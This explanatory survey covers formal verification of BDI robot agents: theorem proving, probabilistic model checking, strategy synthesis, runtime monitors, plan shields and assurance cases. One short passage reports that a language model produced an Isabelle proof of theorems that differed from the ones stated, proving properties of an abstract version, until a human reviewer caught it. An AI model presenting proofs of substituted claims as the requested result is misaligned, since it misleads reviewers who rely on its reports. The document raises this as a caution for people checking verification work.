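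The block example is too simple to demonstrate this advantage. The agent has only one useful action in each situation and passes through six situations from start to finish, so a model checker could answer the same question almost at once. The proof shows that the method is feasible, but not how much work it would take to verify a program with real choices.

Even this example took considerable work. The general framework is about 2,400 lines long and the proof about the block agent another 1,100, or 220 lines per action. Jensen calls such proofs tedious to write by hand and notes that Isabelle's automation is not well suited to them. According to Jensen's home page, *Alexander Birch Jensen*, the work was part of a doctoral project that ran from February 2019 to February 2022. Most of the framework is reusable, so verifying a second agent would take less work.

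The framework handles only a single agent. Like the bigraph model, it also handles only propositional beliefs, so it cannot express "the agent delivers any number of blocks". In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), Jensen also assumes that only the agent's own actions change the environment. Liveness results depend on fairness too, meaning that the agent attempts every action infinitely often. The fairness assumption is harmless for the block agent, because a scheduler that skips impossible actions has only one left to choose.

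The largest gap is between the program and the logic. *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (Jensen, 2021) describes a way to turn GOAL code into logical statements, but it does not formalise that translation in Isabelle, and it simplifies the block agent considerably. The Isabelle proof therefore shows that the theorem follows from the description of the agent, but not that the description matches the code. The bigraph work handles this step better because CAN-verify translates the program automatically, but its faithfulness proof is on paper rather than checked by machine.

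### Language models as proof writers

Language models can now do much of the tedious work. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus turned an AI-written pen-and-paper proof about a type-annotation algorithm into a complete Isabelle proof. The model filled in missing details and improved the structure. It also recognised that a proof by induction would work only for a more general statement, and found that statement.

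Isabelle accepted the proof, but a human reviewer found that some of the theorems were not the ones in the paper. The model had proved two of the main properties, completeness and minimality, for an abstract version of the problem but not for the algorithm's output. The model corrected this after the review.

The experiment did not involve an agent program, but the same mistake would be easy to make with one. A language model could prove that an abstract block-collecting agent always succeeds, and Isabelle would accept the proof even if nothing connected that agent to the GOAL code on the robot. If proofs become easy to produce, the developer's time is better spent reading the theorem, the descriptions of the actions and the translation from the code.

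Researchers are also still formalising the logics themselves. Baston (2025), in *Agent-Based Logics in Dependent Type Theory*, works on the semantics of several logics about agents in a system that checks proofs by checking the types in a program.

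## How are unreliable actions and a changing environment taken into account?

In the bigraph model of CAN, the world changes only through the agent's own actions, which always have exactly their listed effects. A drone that passes every check on this model may still run into bad weather between two steps of a plan.

In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2022), Archibald, Calder and colleagues extended CAN to handle unreliable actions and a changing environment. They point out that a simulation covers one run of the agent in one environment, and that most model checking covers every run but only in a limited environment. Their extension covers every run in every environment that the modeller describes. AJPF's random inputs for the satellite agents served a similar purpose, but the developers wrote those in Java, outside the rules of the agent language.

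### A world that changes between steps

An environment state consists of the facts that the agent's sensors report and any new events for the agent to handle. For each environment state, the modeller lists the states that may come next. In the paper's example, a drone patrols an area until it detects an object of interest. Two facts can change on their own: whether there is an object to detect, and whether the weather is harsh.

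| Environment now | What may come next |
|---|---|
| no object, good weather | no change, an object, harsh weather, or both |
| object, good weather | no change, or harsh weather |
| no object, harsh weather | no change, or an object |
| object, harsh weather | no change |
| harsh weather, and the drone has waited | good weather |

The list has no probabilities, so the model checker tries every possibility at every opportunity. Each reasoning cycle now has three parts:

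1. The environment moves to one of its possible next states.
2. The agent replaces its belief base with the current environment state.
3. The agent takes one step, such as adopting an event or advancing an intention.

In ordinary CAN, an agent that starts its car immediately believes that the engine is on. In the extended version, the action changes the environment, and the agent learns the result when it next perceives the environment. By then, something else may have undone the change. However, the model assumes that the agent perceives the whole environment state correctly, so it can't represent a drone with a broken weather sensor.

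### Flying home in a storm

The drone's program is

```
e_patrol_init : true                     ←  goal(detection, e_patrol_task, false) ; return
e_patrol_task : true                     ←  goal(harsh_weather, e_patrol, false) ; e_pause
e_patrol      : true                     ←  patrol
e_pause       : harsh_weather ∧ ¬parked  ←  activate_parking ; wait
e_pause       : harsh_weather ∧ parked   ←  wait
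```

The drone must never return to base in harsh weather. As a formula, this is

¬E[F(harsh_weather ∧ ¬returned ∧ X X returned)]

The formula has two X's because the drone needs one step to act and another to perceive the result.

PRISM found that the property is false, and the states that violated it revealed two faults. In the first, the weather turns harsh and the drone starts to park, but an object appears before the drone has finished waiting. The condition "detection" then holds, so the drone drops the rest of the patrol task and flies home through the harsh weather. Early success causes this fault, just as it left the valve open on the overflowing tank. In the second, the drone detects an object in good weather, but the weather turns harsh before it sets off for home.

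The researchers fixed the first fault by changing the success condition to "detection and no harsh weather". They fixed the second by putting the return flight inside its own declarative goal, so that the drone pauses in harsh weather. With both changes, the property holds. The corrected design has 282 states instead of 167, and its transition system took 129 seconds to build instead of 54.

Even the corrected drone could meet a storm on the way home. The model doesn't cover this case because "return" is a single action and the weather changes only between steps. To cover it, the modeller would have to divide the flight into stages.

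Both designs adopt every new patrol request, but neither is certain to finish its task. On some runs no object ever appears, and on others the weather turns harsh every time the drone is about to fly. Such persistent bad luck is extremely unlikely, but a model without probabilities can't represent how much less likely it is than ordinary setbacks.

### Putting probabilities on actions and choices

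Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents*, added probabilities to the rules of CAN. An action can now have several outcomes. If a robot drops one product in ten when it moves them in standard wrapping, the modeller writes

move_standard : packed ← [ +success ↦ 0.9, +failure ↦ 0.1 ]

These probabilities describe the world for the purpose of analysis. The deployed robot doesn't draw its outcomes at random.

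The agent's choices can also have probabilities, and the deployed agent may actually use these. The programmer gives each plan, event or intention a weight, which may depend on the agent's current beliefs. The agent then chooses in proportion to the weights, so if two applicable plans have weights 2 and 1, it chooses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose the agent decides to advance an intention, instead of adopting a new event, with probability 0.4. It then picks the packing intention with probability 0.5, and the next action in that intention succeeds with probability 0.9. The step in which the packing action succeeds has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18.

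Once every choice and outcome has a probability, the transition system is a Markov chain. The probabilities on the arrows leaving each state add up to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on how the agent reached it. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching a target from state s. It is 1 if s is a target and 0 if no path leads from s to a target. For any other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

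where P(s, s′) is the probability of stepping from s to s′ and the sum covers all possible next states. PRISM solves these equations and reports the value for the initial state.

### Two products on a production line

The case study involves a robot that wraps two products and moves them into storage. One product spoils after 10 of the agent's steps and the other after 14. Standard wrapping works only if the robot uses it early enough, and it carries the 10% risk above. Premium wrapping always works. The researchers compared six ways of choosing which product to work on next, with the robot always using its preferred applicable plan.

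| How the robot chooses | Both stored | Only one stored | Neither stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the most urgent | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| first come, first served | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| one step of each in turn | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| at random, weighted by urgency | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| the same, but wrapped products no longer count as urgent | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| the same, also allowing for the steps still needed | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |

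The first three policies are common defaults, and none of them ever saves both products. A robot that always works on the most urgent product finishes that one while the other spoils. When the robot chose its wrapping by sampling plans according to preference, instead of always taking the preferred plan, the best figure rose only from 0.97 to 0.98.

These results are good evidence that the order of intentions can matter more than the choice of plan, but the figure of 0.97 applies only to this example. The researchers refined the weights after seeing how earlier ones performed, and the last policy uses a step count from a simulation of a single product. A third product or a shorter deadline would require a new analysis.

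The researchers also raised the failure rate of standard wrapping from 10% to 90%. Under the most-urgent-first policy, the chance of storing the first product fell from over 90% to below 40%. Under the best policy, the chance of storing both fell by no more than 20%. The researchers explain that switching between products often delays the robot until standard wrapping is no longer applicable, so it uses premium wrapping instead. Some of the policy's robustness therefore comes from using more expensive bags, and the model doesn't include their cost.

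### Leaving the choices open

A Markov chain evaluates one policy at a time. To find the best possible policy, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, kept the probabilities of action outcomes but left the agent's choices open. The model then becomes a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states S
- an initial state s̄
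- a set of choices α, such as "advance intention 2" or "select plan 1"
- a function δ that gives, for each state and each choice available in it, a probability distribution over the next state.

The members of α are usually called "actions", but using that name here could lead readers to confuse them with the agent's own actions, such as wrapping a product.

A strategy specifies which choice to make in each state. Fixing a strategy turns the decision process into a Markov chain with one probability of success. Pmax is the highest probability that any strategy achieves, and Pmin is the lowest. If Pmin is 0.8, every strategy succeeds at least 80% of the time. If Pmax is 0.8 but Pmin is lower, the developer has to make the agent follow a suitable strategy to reach 80%.

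### One battery and two jobs

Suppose a drone has to photograph a bridge and deliver a package, and has one spare battery. Each goal has a plan that uses the battery and a plan that doesn't. Every plan ends by testing whether it worked. After a failure, the drone tries the goal's other plan, unless that plan needs a battery it has already used. The plans succeed with these probabilities:

| Goal | With the spare battery | Without it |
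|---|---|---|
| photograph the bridge | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| deliver the package | 0.95 | 0.50 |

First, suppose the drone finishes one job before starting the other and uses the battery as soon as it can. If it begins with the photographs, it has two chances to take them, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The delivery has to manage without the battery, and the probability of completing both jobs is

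0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48

If it begins with the delivery, the probability is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.975 × 0.6 = 0.585

The plans and their chances are the same, but changing the order of the intentions adds over ten percentage points.

A model checker can find a better strategy by working backwards from the end of the mission. Suppose the drone first tries to take the photographs without the battery.

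1. With probability 0.6 this works. The drone can then use both delivery plans, and it succeeds with probability 0.975.
2. With probability 0.4 it fails. The photographs now need the battery and the delivery must do without it, so the drone completes both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The total is 0.6 × 0.975 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.765. Starting with the delivery and no battery gives the same value, while the two first moves that use the battery give 0.48 and 0.585. Pmax is therefore 0.765. Taking the worst choice each time instead gives a Pmin of 0.48. The best strategy is to save the battery until a job fails and then use it for that job. A fixed preference for one job or one type of plan cannot express this strategy, because the right choice depends on what has already happened.

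### What the checkers found

Archibald and colleagues applied this method to a new version of the packing robot in which premium bags can fail too. Wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a standard bag and 10% with a premium bag.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| lowest probability of storing both products | 0 |
| highest probability of storing both products | 0.6561 |
| highest probability, using at least one standard bag | 0.3969 |
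| highest probability, using two standard bags | 0 |

The second figure is 0.9⁴ because four actions must all succeed, and the third is 0.7² × 0.9². PRISM also produced the strategy that gives the best result, which is to wrap the more urgent product, wrap the other one, and then move both into storage. The lowest probability is 0 because a robot that chooses badly will always let at least one product spoil.

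The second example is a rover that has to carry out experiments at two sites and return to base. Its Pmin is also 0, even though every movement in the model succeeds. The rover can drive to site 1, switch to its other intention before starting the experiment, and drive to site 2, then do the same in reverse. CAN discards each plan after the agent has tried it, so the rover eventually runs out of plans for moving and the mission stops.

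The rover's maximum probability of success (Pmax) is 1, but the first strategy that Storm returned included unnecessary trips. The researchers had asked only for the highest probability of success, which the extra trips did not reduce. When they asked for the shortest travelling distance, Storm returned a sensible strategy in which the rover finishes the work at each site in turn and then returns. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) uses the same feature of Storm to find optimal strategies for the board game Orchard.

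Minimising distance works only if the rover is certain to reach its goal, because PRISM and Storm treat the expected distance as infinite if there is any chance that it never will. A developer whose rover has unreliable wheels would therefore need a more cumbersome model to find the strategy with the shortest expected distance among those most likely to succeed.

The paper gives no state counts for the packing robot or the rover, and both examples have only two tasks, so it offers little evidence about how the method scales.

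These models also assume that the agent is sure of its beliefs. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) replaces each belief with two numbers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger. The paper's example is a submarine that inspects a pipeline. Far from the seabed, it sees more of the pipeline but less accurately, while close to the seabed it risks catching seaweed in its thrusters. The researchers extended CAN-verify to handle such agents. The method treats beliefs as independent, which would be wrong if, for example, murky water affected several of them at once.

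### Adding probabilities to an AJPF program

Developers who use AJPF can get probabilities in a different way. AJPF could already export the states it explored to PRISM, but it did not record how likely each branch was. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) added a Java class called Choice, which holds a list of options and their probabilities. When the program runs normally, it picks one option at random. AJPF instead tries every option in turn and labels each branch with its probability. PRISM then reads the result as a Markov chain.

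The researchers tested this on an unmanned aircraft whose agent takes evasive action when it believes a collision is coming. The aircraft's radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time. The agent program contains no probabilities, so they put the radar's unreliability in the environment model.

Without PRISM, AJPF can check that if the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades. The agent satisfies this property even when the radar misses the other aircraft, because it then never forms the belief. With PRISM, the researchers could calculate how likely the aircraft is to evade whenever a collision is really possible. The result was 0.9, which is the radar reliability they had entered, and they present it as a test of the translation. The result would be much harder to predict for a program with several sensors and fallback plans.

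The researchers then tried a longer program with 22 plans, in which the aircraft also asks air traffic control for permission to taxi and take off. AJPF's model generation times ranged from 1 second for the simple aircraft (16 states) to 19 seconds for the largest version (408 states). PRISM took 1.3 seconds on each model, mostly to start up. Yang and Holvoet compare PRISM's 1.3 seconds on the 98-state version with about 0.14 seconds for Storm on a different Markov chain, but such short times on different models are little evidence of which tool is better for large ones.

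As with AJPF alone, the model comes from the program itself, but a certification authority might require the developer to qualify the second tool separately, which can be expensive.

### Guessed probabilities

The probabilities of action outcomes are design-time estimates. Suppose the 0.9 for each premium-bag action came from 27 successes in 30 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 0.74 to 0.97. If all four actions share that rate, the best chance of storing both products is between 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30 and 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89, so quoting it as 0.6561 would be misleading.

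The choice of bag is better supported. If standard bags succeed 70% of the time at each step, premium bags are better across the whole range. A developer can often trust a model's ranking of two designs even without trusting its figure for either one.

According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM accepts an interval such as [0.85, 0.95] in place of a single probability and computes a result that holds for every value in the interval. The lower end is the useful figure for a safety argument.

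### Failures that come together

In the battery example, the value of 0.765 assumes that the two plans without the battery fail independently. If strong wind instead causes most of their failures, each plan could keep its own success rate, but the delivery would work without the battery only on days when the photography would too. Both plans would work on 50% of days, only the photography plan on 10%, and neither on 40%.

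On the days when neither works, one battery can't rescue both jobs. The probability of completing both under the best strategy falls to

0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.595

Using the battery for the delivery from the start now also gives 0.595, so holding it back no longer has an advantage. The more complicated strategy had scored better in the model because of an unstated assumption about the weather.

A model that treats repeated attempts as independent can overestimate an agent's chance of success. Suppose a robot opens a door with probability 0.7 and has a declarative goal that makes it keep trying. The model gives the robot a 97.3% chance of opening the door within three attempts, and a 100% chance if it keeps trying indefinitely. But if the failures occur because the door is locked 30% of the time, the robot's chance stays at 70% however often it tries.

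A modeller can represent both cases by adding a fact such as "strong wind" or "door locked", giving it an initial probability, and making the action outcomes depend on it. This increases the number of states, and the modeller has to know about the common cause.

### Events that nobody modelled

The search drone study contains an example of a missing event. It describes a low battery as a reason to stop patrolling, but the listed plans and environment cover only harsh weather. The proof that the corrected drone never flies home in a storm therefore applies to a drone whose battery never runs down. It doesn't establish what a parked drone should do if its battery is nearly empty and the storm continues.

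Adding the battery as a third changing fact could double the largest number of next states from four to eight. The computer could easily handle this, but someone has to notice that the battery is missing from the model. Intervals don't help, because they widen the probabilities of outcomes already in the model. Pmin doesn't help either, because it is the worst case only among the events the modeller included.

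## How do separate checks add up to a case for the whole system?

A robot with a BDI agent usually has three parts. Sensing software turns laser scans and camera images into beliefs, the agent decides what to do, and control software turns its decisions into motion. Developers need different methods for each part because a model checker can check all of an agent's few thousand states, but not every possible laser scan. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes using model checking for the agent's choices, runtime monitoring to test the assumptions about its environment, and compositional techniques to join the proof about the agent to evidence about the other components.

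For a robot that must not run into things, the argument might look like this.

| Part | Claim | Methods that can support it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | If an obstacle is closer than distance d, the agent believes "too close" within t₁ seconds | tests on recorded data, trials on site | the tests resemble the site, and the sensor works |
| Agent | If the agent believes "too close", it orders a stop within t₂ seconds | model checking or theorem proving for the decision, measurement for the time | the beliefs match the world, and the model covers every input |
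| Control | After a stop order, the robot halts within distance b | proof on a model of the motors, braking tests | the order arrives, and the floor and brakes are as modelled |

If the robot never exceeds speed v and the obstacle stands still, the three claims together imply that the robot halts at least d − v(t₁ + t₂) − b away from it. The claims combine only if each one starts from the condition that the previous one ends with. The boundary between sensing and beliefs is usually the weakest, because the evidence there is statistical. If the sensing software misses one obstacle in a thousand, the robot will drive at the missed obstacles even if its agent has been flawlessly verified.

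### The robot that left rubbish behind

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, asked how much of this job formal verification can do. His example is a robot that moves around a grid, senses how much rubbish is at each location, picks it up and carries it to a bin. He gave an informal proof that it always finishes, using a measure of the work left:

M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

Here h is the amount of rubbish the robot is holding, and w(ℓ) is the amount it believes is at location ℓ. For a location it hasn't sensed yet, w(ℓ) is one more than the largest amount any location has. Picking up rubbish halves the rubbish's contribution to M. Dropping it in a bin and sensing a new location also reduce M, and the robot never moves twice in a row. M must therefore reach 0, and the robot is then holding nothing and believes the grid is clean.

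Winikoff then ran the program with beliefs that did not match the grid.

| Mismatch at one location | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| it believes a dirty location is clean | it never goes there, and finishes with rubbish left on the grid |
| it believes a clean location is dirty | it tries to pick up nothing, for ever |
| it believes there is 1 unit of rubbish, but there are 3 | it picks up all 3, believes that −2 remain, and eventually has no plan it can carry out |
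| it believes there is 1 unit, but there are 2 | it believes that −1 remain, which happens to be the program's code for "unknown", so it senses again and recovers |

The proof had relied on the unstated assumption that any beliefs the robot had were correct. It had also relied on the grid containing at least one bin.

Winikoff's second complaint concerns specifications. A robot cannot clean a room it cannot enter, so "always succeeds" is too strong. He suggests

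(I ∧ ∃A. [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

where I describes the starting situation, G is the goal, P is the robot's program, A is a sequence of actions, and [A]G means that G must hold after A. The robot has to succeed whenever some sequence of actions would. Winikoff points out that even this demands too much. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one, a winning sequence exists, but the robot cannot know which it is.

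"Eventually succeeds" is too weak a requirement because it sets no time limit. Winikoff ran the robot from 57,344 starting situations on a 2 × 2 grid. It travelled 6.18 squares on average and 26 at worst. The worst case came up only four times, so random testing would probably miss it.

He also argues that verification usually ignores people. He cites Donald MacKenzie's count of about 1,100 accidental deaths involving computers. MacKenzie attributed over 90% of them to faulty interaction between people and machines, and no more than 3% to software errors. The count ends in 1992, so the proportions may be quite different for autonomous robots, but the count is still a good reason not to spend a whole safety budget on proving code correct.

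Winikoff doesn't conclude that developers should give up on proof. Separate proofs about two sub-goals can be joined, unlike separate tests, if the first proves everything the second assumes.

His remedy is to connect testing and proof by comparisons that change one thing at a time. He first compared random tests with a systematic run through almost 36 million starting situations. On grids with a bin, the systematic run found four kinds of error. A hundred random tests found two of them, and a thousand found all four. He then repeated the systematic run, within somewhat different limits, on a separate model that followed the definitions in the proof. This showed that the model rejected negative amounts of rubbish and the program did not. When he required a bin and no false beliefs at the start, the errors disappeared, as expected from the proof.

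This is a sensible way to expose hidden assumptions, but it worked here because Winikoff had included false beliefs among the starting situations. It would not have revealed what happens if the robot spills rubbish on the way to the bin, which neither the program nor the model allows for.

### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) assembled several kinds of evidence for a real robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini carrying out a nuclear inspection task. Navigation software plans the routes and drives the robot. It is built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for passing messages between robot programs, and relies on probabilistic methods that the researchers could not fully verify. The BDI agent is a separate safety function that can override the navigation software.

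The researchers implemented one requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately.

1. A Java program reads the laser scanner. If the nearest reading is under 5 cm, it gives the agent the belief "too close".
2. The agent's only plan responds to this belief. It orders a stop and then adds the belief "stopped".
3. An orchestrator, a small program between the navigation software and the wheels, replaces the navigation software's velocity commands with zero.

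They used AJPF to check the agent's decision in step 2. The property was

□(B(agent, too_close) → ◇B(agent, stopped))

AJPF cannot express time limits, so the requirement's "immediately" became "eventually" in the property. This is a substantial loss, because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The plan also adds the belief "stopped" whether or not the wheels have stopped. Ending the property with A(agent, stop_moving) would at least have tied it to the agent's order to stop.

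The part of the verification environment printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". If the full environment doesn't supply it either, the property holds trivially, and even an agent with no plans would pass. This agent has only one two-step plan, so anyone can read the program and see that it responds correctly. In a larger agent, the same gap could hide a real fault.

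For the orchestrator, the researchers used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier automatically proves that code meets conditions written into it. They proved that after a stop request the orchestrator sets every velocity command to zero, and that otherwise it passes commands on unchanged. The orchestrator is a Python program, so the proof applies to a model of it that they wrote by hand.

That model sends a zero only when the next velocity command comes in, so the proof does not cover the case where the navigation software crashes just after ordering the robot forward. In the paper's description, the orchestrator lets the robot drive again once stop signals cease, but in the model it does so only after receiving an explicit "false".

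In the experiments, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position, first in a simulated waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software, and the agent still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles, some while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. This is reasonable evidence that the parts work together and that the navigation software needs supervision. The paper does not give the number of runs or the distances at which the robot stopped.

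Benjumea and colleagues want the safety function to be independent of the software it supervises, but in this prototype both use the same laser scanner and computer. If the scanner misses a pane of glass, the navigation software may drive towards it and the agent won't intervene. They call the work a proof of concept and describe separate hardware as a goal. They also acknowledge that stopping is not always safe, for instance next to a hazard, and that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. An agent is more useful when the safe response involves a choice, such as going back to the door, but it then also needs an accurate belief about its location.

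### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions behind a proof can be checked while the robot is working. In *Recognising assumption violations in autonomous systems verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use the same description of the environment for both the proof and these checks.

1. Before deployment, the developer writes a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events the environment may produce.
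2. A tool turns it into the environment in which AJPF checks the agent.
3. If the agent passes, a monitor generated from the same expression compares it with the events that actually occur in operation.

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses trace expressions because they can describe more patterns than ordinary temporal logic. One example is a series of nested requests, each of which must get its own reply.

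The published data for the assumption-violation work include two cruise-control agents. Suppose the developer of such an agent assumes that the driver never presses the brake and accelerator at the same time. AJPF can then skip those cases, which shortens the search. If a faulty pedal sensor later reports both, the monitor raises an alarm. The car is then in a situation that the proof doesn't cover, though it may not be in danger. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* proposes special reasoning about the system's current safety in such situations. As a result, a car might hand control back to the driver.

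Stricter assumptions make the proof easier but cause more alarms, so the developer has to choose how much to assume. A monitor also can't detect false information that looks normal. For example, a laser scanner stuck on "nothing nearby" produces a sequence of events that any reasonable environment model allows. Detecting this fault requires a second sensor or an extra assumption, such as "in a store full of drums, the scanner never reports empty space for ten minutes".

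Language-model agents can use a similar arrangement. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a plan beforehand, blocks tool calls that would violate the specification, and aborts if a tool's result contradicts the description used to verify the plan.

### Shields around plans

*Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) describes monitors that are attached to individual plans and can intervene. The programmer labels a plan with a temporal formula, and the resulting "safety shield" stays active until the plan ends. This addresses a weakness of context conditions, which the agent tests only when it selects a plan.

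Before each step, the shield checks whether adding it to the steps so far would violate the formula. If so, the shield blocks the step and the plan fails. The agent then undoes the plan's earlier steps in reverse order, using the developer's list of opposite actions, and posts the goal again. It skips plans it has already tried, so it can't repeat the same one forever.

In one example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste at waypoints 1 and 3. Its fast plan goes through waypoint 2 and its slower plan through waypoint 4. The shield requires the radiation reading to stay low.

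Suppose radiation is high at waypoint 2. The rover gets the reading only when it arrives, so the shield can't prevent the exposure. It blocks the next step, in which the agent would record the reading as a belief. The rover then drives back to waypoint 1 and takes the other route. If waypoint 3 is the radioactive one instead, the rover reaches it, drives all the way back, and then goes to waypoint 3 again by the slower route, because the agent records which plan failed but not why. The shield usefully limits how long the rover stays in a dangerous place, but it doesn't support the claim that the rover never enters high radiation.

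Some actions can't be undone, and the agent reverses only what the shielded plan did, not changes by other plans or agents. The checks add modest computing time. Ferrando and Cardoso's tool added them to about 1,000 plans in under half a second. At runtime, the extra time grows in proportion to the number of steps checked and is greatest when shielded plans call other shielded plans.

In a later version, described in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025), the agent suspends an intention instead of failing it. These shields also react to events caused by other plans and other agents. When an outside event violates the formula, the agent generates a condition requiring the opposite of each event, from the violation onwards, to occur before the intention resumes. For example, if another agent added a belief, someone has to remove it.

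The test case for this was an assistant that books a dentist's appointment for 15:00. Partway through, the user blocks that time, and the assistant suspends the booking. When the user frees the time again, the assistant resumes and completes the booking. But the plan's first step sends the request to the dentist, and suspending the plan does not recall the message. If the time had stayed blocked, the dentist might have kept an appointment that the user could not attend.

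Suspension can be worse than failure in a physical system. An agent that suspends its tank-filling plan between opening and closing the valve will flood the room. The intention may also never resume, because the condition can include harmless events that nobody will reverse. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that the generated conditions may be stricter than necessary, and a suitable one may not exist. They also assume that the agent can observe every relevant event, and they leave actions out of this version because actions often have irreversible effects.

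### When the plan library changes

A proof about an agent covers only the plan library the agent had at the time. Robots that work for years far from any engineer will need new plans, since their parts wear out and their surroundings change.

*Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019) proposes a way for a Mars rover to repair its own plans when an action stops working. Every action has an explicit precondition and postcondition.

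1. It finds every plan that uses the action.
2. For each plan, it works out what will be true by the time it reaches that action.
3. It asks an automated planner for other actions that lead from there to the plan's postcondition, and puts them in place of the faulty one.
4. In an offline period, such as the Martian night, a model checker verifies the changed library.

In the researchers' experiment, the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 becomes unusable, and the planner replaces it with a detour through waypoint 3. This repairs all three of the rover's missions, though one now starts at waypoint 3, goes to waypoint 1, and then goes back through waypoint 3 to reach waypoint 2.

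A replacement is valid by their definition if the new plan brings about the old postcondition whenever the old precondition holds. The definition assumes that nothing else changes the world and that the agent does not interleave the plan with any other. It does not require the new plan to avoid everything the old one avoided. Suppose there is soft sand at waypoint 3, and the original proof established that the first mission never goes there. The repaired mission is still valid by this definition if it sends the rover through waypoint 3, where it gets stuck.

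The last step, checking the new library, is therefore essential. Cardoso and colleagues chose the Gwendolen language so that AJPF could do this check, but in their experiment they demonstrate only the replacement. They also do not say what the rover should do if the check fails.

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* goes further and proposes that the agent use machine learning to learn new descriptions of its actions, for example that a journey now takes longer. It suggests that an agent may not need complete re-verification if a new action achieves all or some of what the old one did, but leaves the exact conditions to future research. The detour through the sand shows how risky it could be to skip complete re-verification. The paper also warns that learning from failure may be unsafe for machines such as drones, which should make a controlled stop instead. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*,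 Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues later developed agents that update their action descriptions and plans when actions stop performing as expected.

### Answering an inspector's questions

Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that lets people question a robot about its decisions. All the system's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains the BDI agent and an "Explainer". Other components may exchange messages directly, but the Central Executive must get a copy. The architecture confines machine learning to narrower functions, such as classifying images, and the agent receives the results as beliefs.

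The Explainer handles two kinds of question. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the Explainer looks up the plan the agent chose and the beliefs behind the choice. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the Explainer has the agent attempt the instruction as a "dry run" and reports what prevented it, such as a drum too close to X.

Luckcuck and colleagues work through both examples on paper but have not built the system. The dry run would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. Even then, it would test one instruction in one situation, whereas AJPF covers every situation in its environment model. A faithful explanation can also rest on a false belief, such as one taken from a wrong map.

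The Explainer's most useful feature for assurance may be that it stores raw sensor data next to the beliefs derived from them. An operator who is told there is an obstacle ahead could ask for the picture and see whether there is one. Few other proposals let a person check directly whether a belief matches the world.

### One argument for the regulator

An assurance case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Winikoff recommended such arguments in 2010, noting that several British standards already used them. The developer starts with a claim about the world, such as "no rubbish is left", rather than "the robot believes that no rubbish is left", and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. This makes a false assumption harder to overlook, because "the robot's beliefs are correct" becomes a claim that needs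 its own evidence.

Researchers who build verification tools for agents seem to have largely accepted Winikoff's argument. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) presents runtime verification, other formal methods and simulation-based testing as techniques to use together. Winikoff himself co-wrote *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* with Fisher, Schlingloff and colleagues (2021).

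Keeping the argument up to date is harder than writing it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, object that developers often treat assurance before deployment and in operation as separate activities, which leaves them with fragmented arguments that can't adapt when the system changes. In a connected argument, engineers could trace each change to the claims it affects. If they replace the inspection robot's laser scanner, they need new evidence about sensing, but the proof about the agent's decisions still holds as long as the new scanner produces the same kinds of belief. If they add a plan, they have to redo the proof but can keep the evidence about sensing.

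Certification means verifying a system against a regulator's requirements, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. They would like systems to do part of this themselves. A regulator would then have to trust the certifying program, which moves the problem to a smaller piece of software. Benjumea and colleagues expect that licensees or regulators would have to accept AJPF and Dafny as tools before anyone could deploy a robot like theirs at a British nuclear site. Representatives of the nuclear regulator have written principles with Luckcuck and others, including that autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible".

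None of the evidence for Safe-ROS concerns the people who would work with it. If stops were as frequent as in the simulation, an operator with an inspection to finish might switch the safety function off.
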